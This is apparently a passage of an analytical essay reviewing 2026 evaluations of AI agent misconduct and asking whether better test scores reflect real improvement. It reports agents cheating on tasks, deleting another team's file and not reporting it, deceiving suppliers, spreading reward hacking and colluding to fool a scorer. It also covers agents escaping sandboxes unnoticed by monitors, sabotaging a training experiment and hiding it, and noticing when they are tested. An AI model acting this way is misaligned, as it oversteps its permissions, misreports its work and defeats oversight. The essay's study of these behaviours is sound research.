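More outside organisations now test how models behave. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and the company keeps the items private so that they stay out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

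| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
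| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. The order of the leading models is therefore uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that researchers usually rely on human inspection or language-model judges to decide what counts as cheating, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes one aspect of honesty checkable, at least for the loopholes the researchers thought of.

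A low cheating rate in one test is weak evidence of good conduct in another. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) describes a test that gave the three models a simulated year to make as much money as possible from a vending machine. All three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5, which rarely cheated in Gray Swan's test, invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms already agreed.

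Agents also cheat more when they see other agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents built from six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A single agent's score may therefore be a poor predictor of how a large team behaves. Faisal reports that in July 2026 some 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive a benchmark's scorer.

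### Misconduct and capability

If more skill training made misconduct worse, and value training failed to keep up, newer and stronger models should behave worse. Anthropic's recent releases have mostly done better in tests than the models before them. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported on Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and its successor Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. In Gray Swan's test, the rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 models, at 8.0% to 19.5%, also cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Flash belongs to a cheaper line of models, so the comparison is not direct.

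The improvement has not been steady. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview, an earlier model. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI company that was about to run a training experiment the model might object to. They ran the scenario 20 times with each model and counted how often it blocked or altered the experiment without permission.

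| Model | Runs with unauthorised intervention |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 |

The Claude and GPT models in this test always told the team what they had done, but Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its intervention in 11 runs. With only 20 runs, the difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could easily be chance, but the drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is too large to be chance. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank models. They had refined the scenario against particular models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model's low rate may only mean that they had not found a version in which it would intervene.

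Comparisons across developers are also inconclusive. The strongest models in Gray Swan's test are among the best behaved, but they also come from two companies that publish a lot of research on conduct. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* looked for the same pattern in cybersecurity tests that required models to find a hidden code without breaking the rules. Every model tried to cheat in some runs. In one case, a setup error made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. Across developers, more capable models did not cheat more often. AISI concludes that the rate of cheating depends heavily on the details of training, including alignment training, and not on capability alone.

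Falling misconduct rates count against the argument's conclusion that value training is failing to keep pace, but they do not refute the fourth premise. If Anthropic cut misconduct by adding a great deal of value training, the premise would be true and the company would have met the demand for it.

Risk can also grow while the rate of misconduct stays stable. AISI notes that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and do more damage. In another AISI experiment, researchers told models to try to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions. A pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped unnoticed 45% of the time in the weakest sandbox, according to 凤凰网科技, while earlier models had done so less than 15% of the time. A hypothetical model that misbehaves in 10% of runs and goes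 unnoticed in 15% of those would commit undetected misconduct in 1.5% of all runs. If its successor misbehaved in only 4% of runs but went unnoticed in 45% of those, the rate of undetected misconduct would rise to 1.8%.

### Tests that the model suspects

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. One of its findings, as 凤凰网科技 reports, is that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This affects how much weight the improved conduct scores deserve.

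The 96% figure is less damning than it looks in one respect, because a model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is. The figure also needs a comparison with ordinary use, which it doesn't include. If a model raised the question just as often in real conversations, raising it would not help distinguish tests from real use. But models do seem able to tell the difference. In a separate study of sabotage, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish the institute's scenarios from real deployment data when prompted to do so.

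The figure is also high enough that suspicion of being tested could in principle explain Mythos 5.2's whole fall from 39% to 3.1%. Earlier models could be checked for this. o3, for example, mentioned being tested too rarely for suspicion to explain most of its improvement. Comparing Mythos 5.2's runs with and without suspicion wouldn't settle the matter. If the sandbox tests had the same rate of suspicion, only about 40 of every 1,000 runs would be free of it, and a 3% misconduct rate would produce about one incident among them.

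Suspicion of being tested may not explain all of the improvement. Anthropic found significant awareness of being tested in Mythos 5 as well, some of it unspoken, and that model still went outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Suspicion doesn't always go with better behaviour, either. In the study by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the model that most often mentioned it might be in an evaluation, in 12 of 20 runs, and it also behaved worst. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Anthropic's figures most likely reflect a real improvement in conduct during tests, but nobody can yet tell what the size of that improvement implies for conduct in ordinary use.

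### Why observation cannot isolate the cause

A finished model reflects the combined effect of everything its developer did, so outsiders cannot use data on released models to separate the effects of skill training and value training. Suppose that skill training raised a model's misconduct rate by 10 points and value training lowered it by 12. Outsiders would see a fall of 2 points, as they would if skill training had raised the rate by 1 point and value training had lowered it by 3. In the first case the developer depends heavily on value training and the fourth premise looks strong, while in the second value training hardly matters.

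Other changes make the cause even harder to identify. Between releases, a developer may fix loopholes in its training environments, use a larger base model, filter its data or add instructions to the start of every conversation. It may also train on scenarios that resemble the tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Comparisons between models from different developers involve all of these differences at once.

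Even the developer may not be able to tell afterwards which changes caused a problem. Each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, and the sycophancy appeared after the company combined them. OpenAI had access to every detail of the training, yet its early assessment was only that each change may have played a part.

Developers could publish better evidence without revealing how they build their models. They could report conduct scores before and after each stage of one training run, and list separately how much compute went to verifiable rewards and to judged rewards. A second run that changed only the amount of skill training would test the fourth premise directly.
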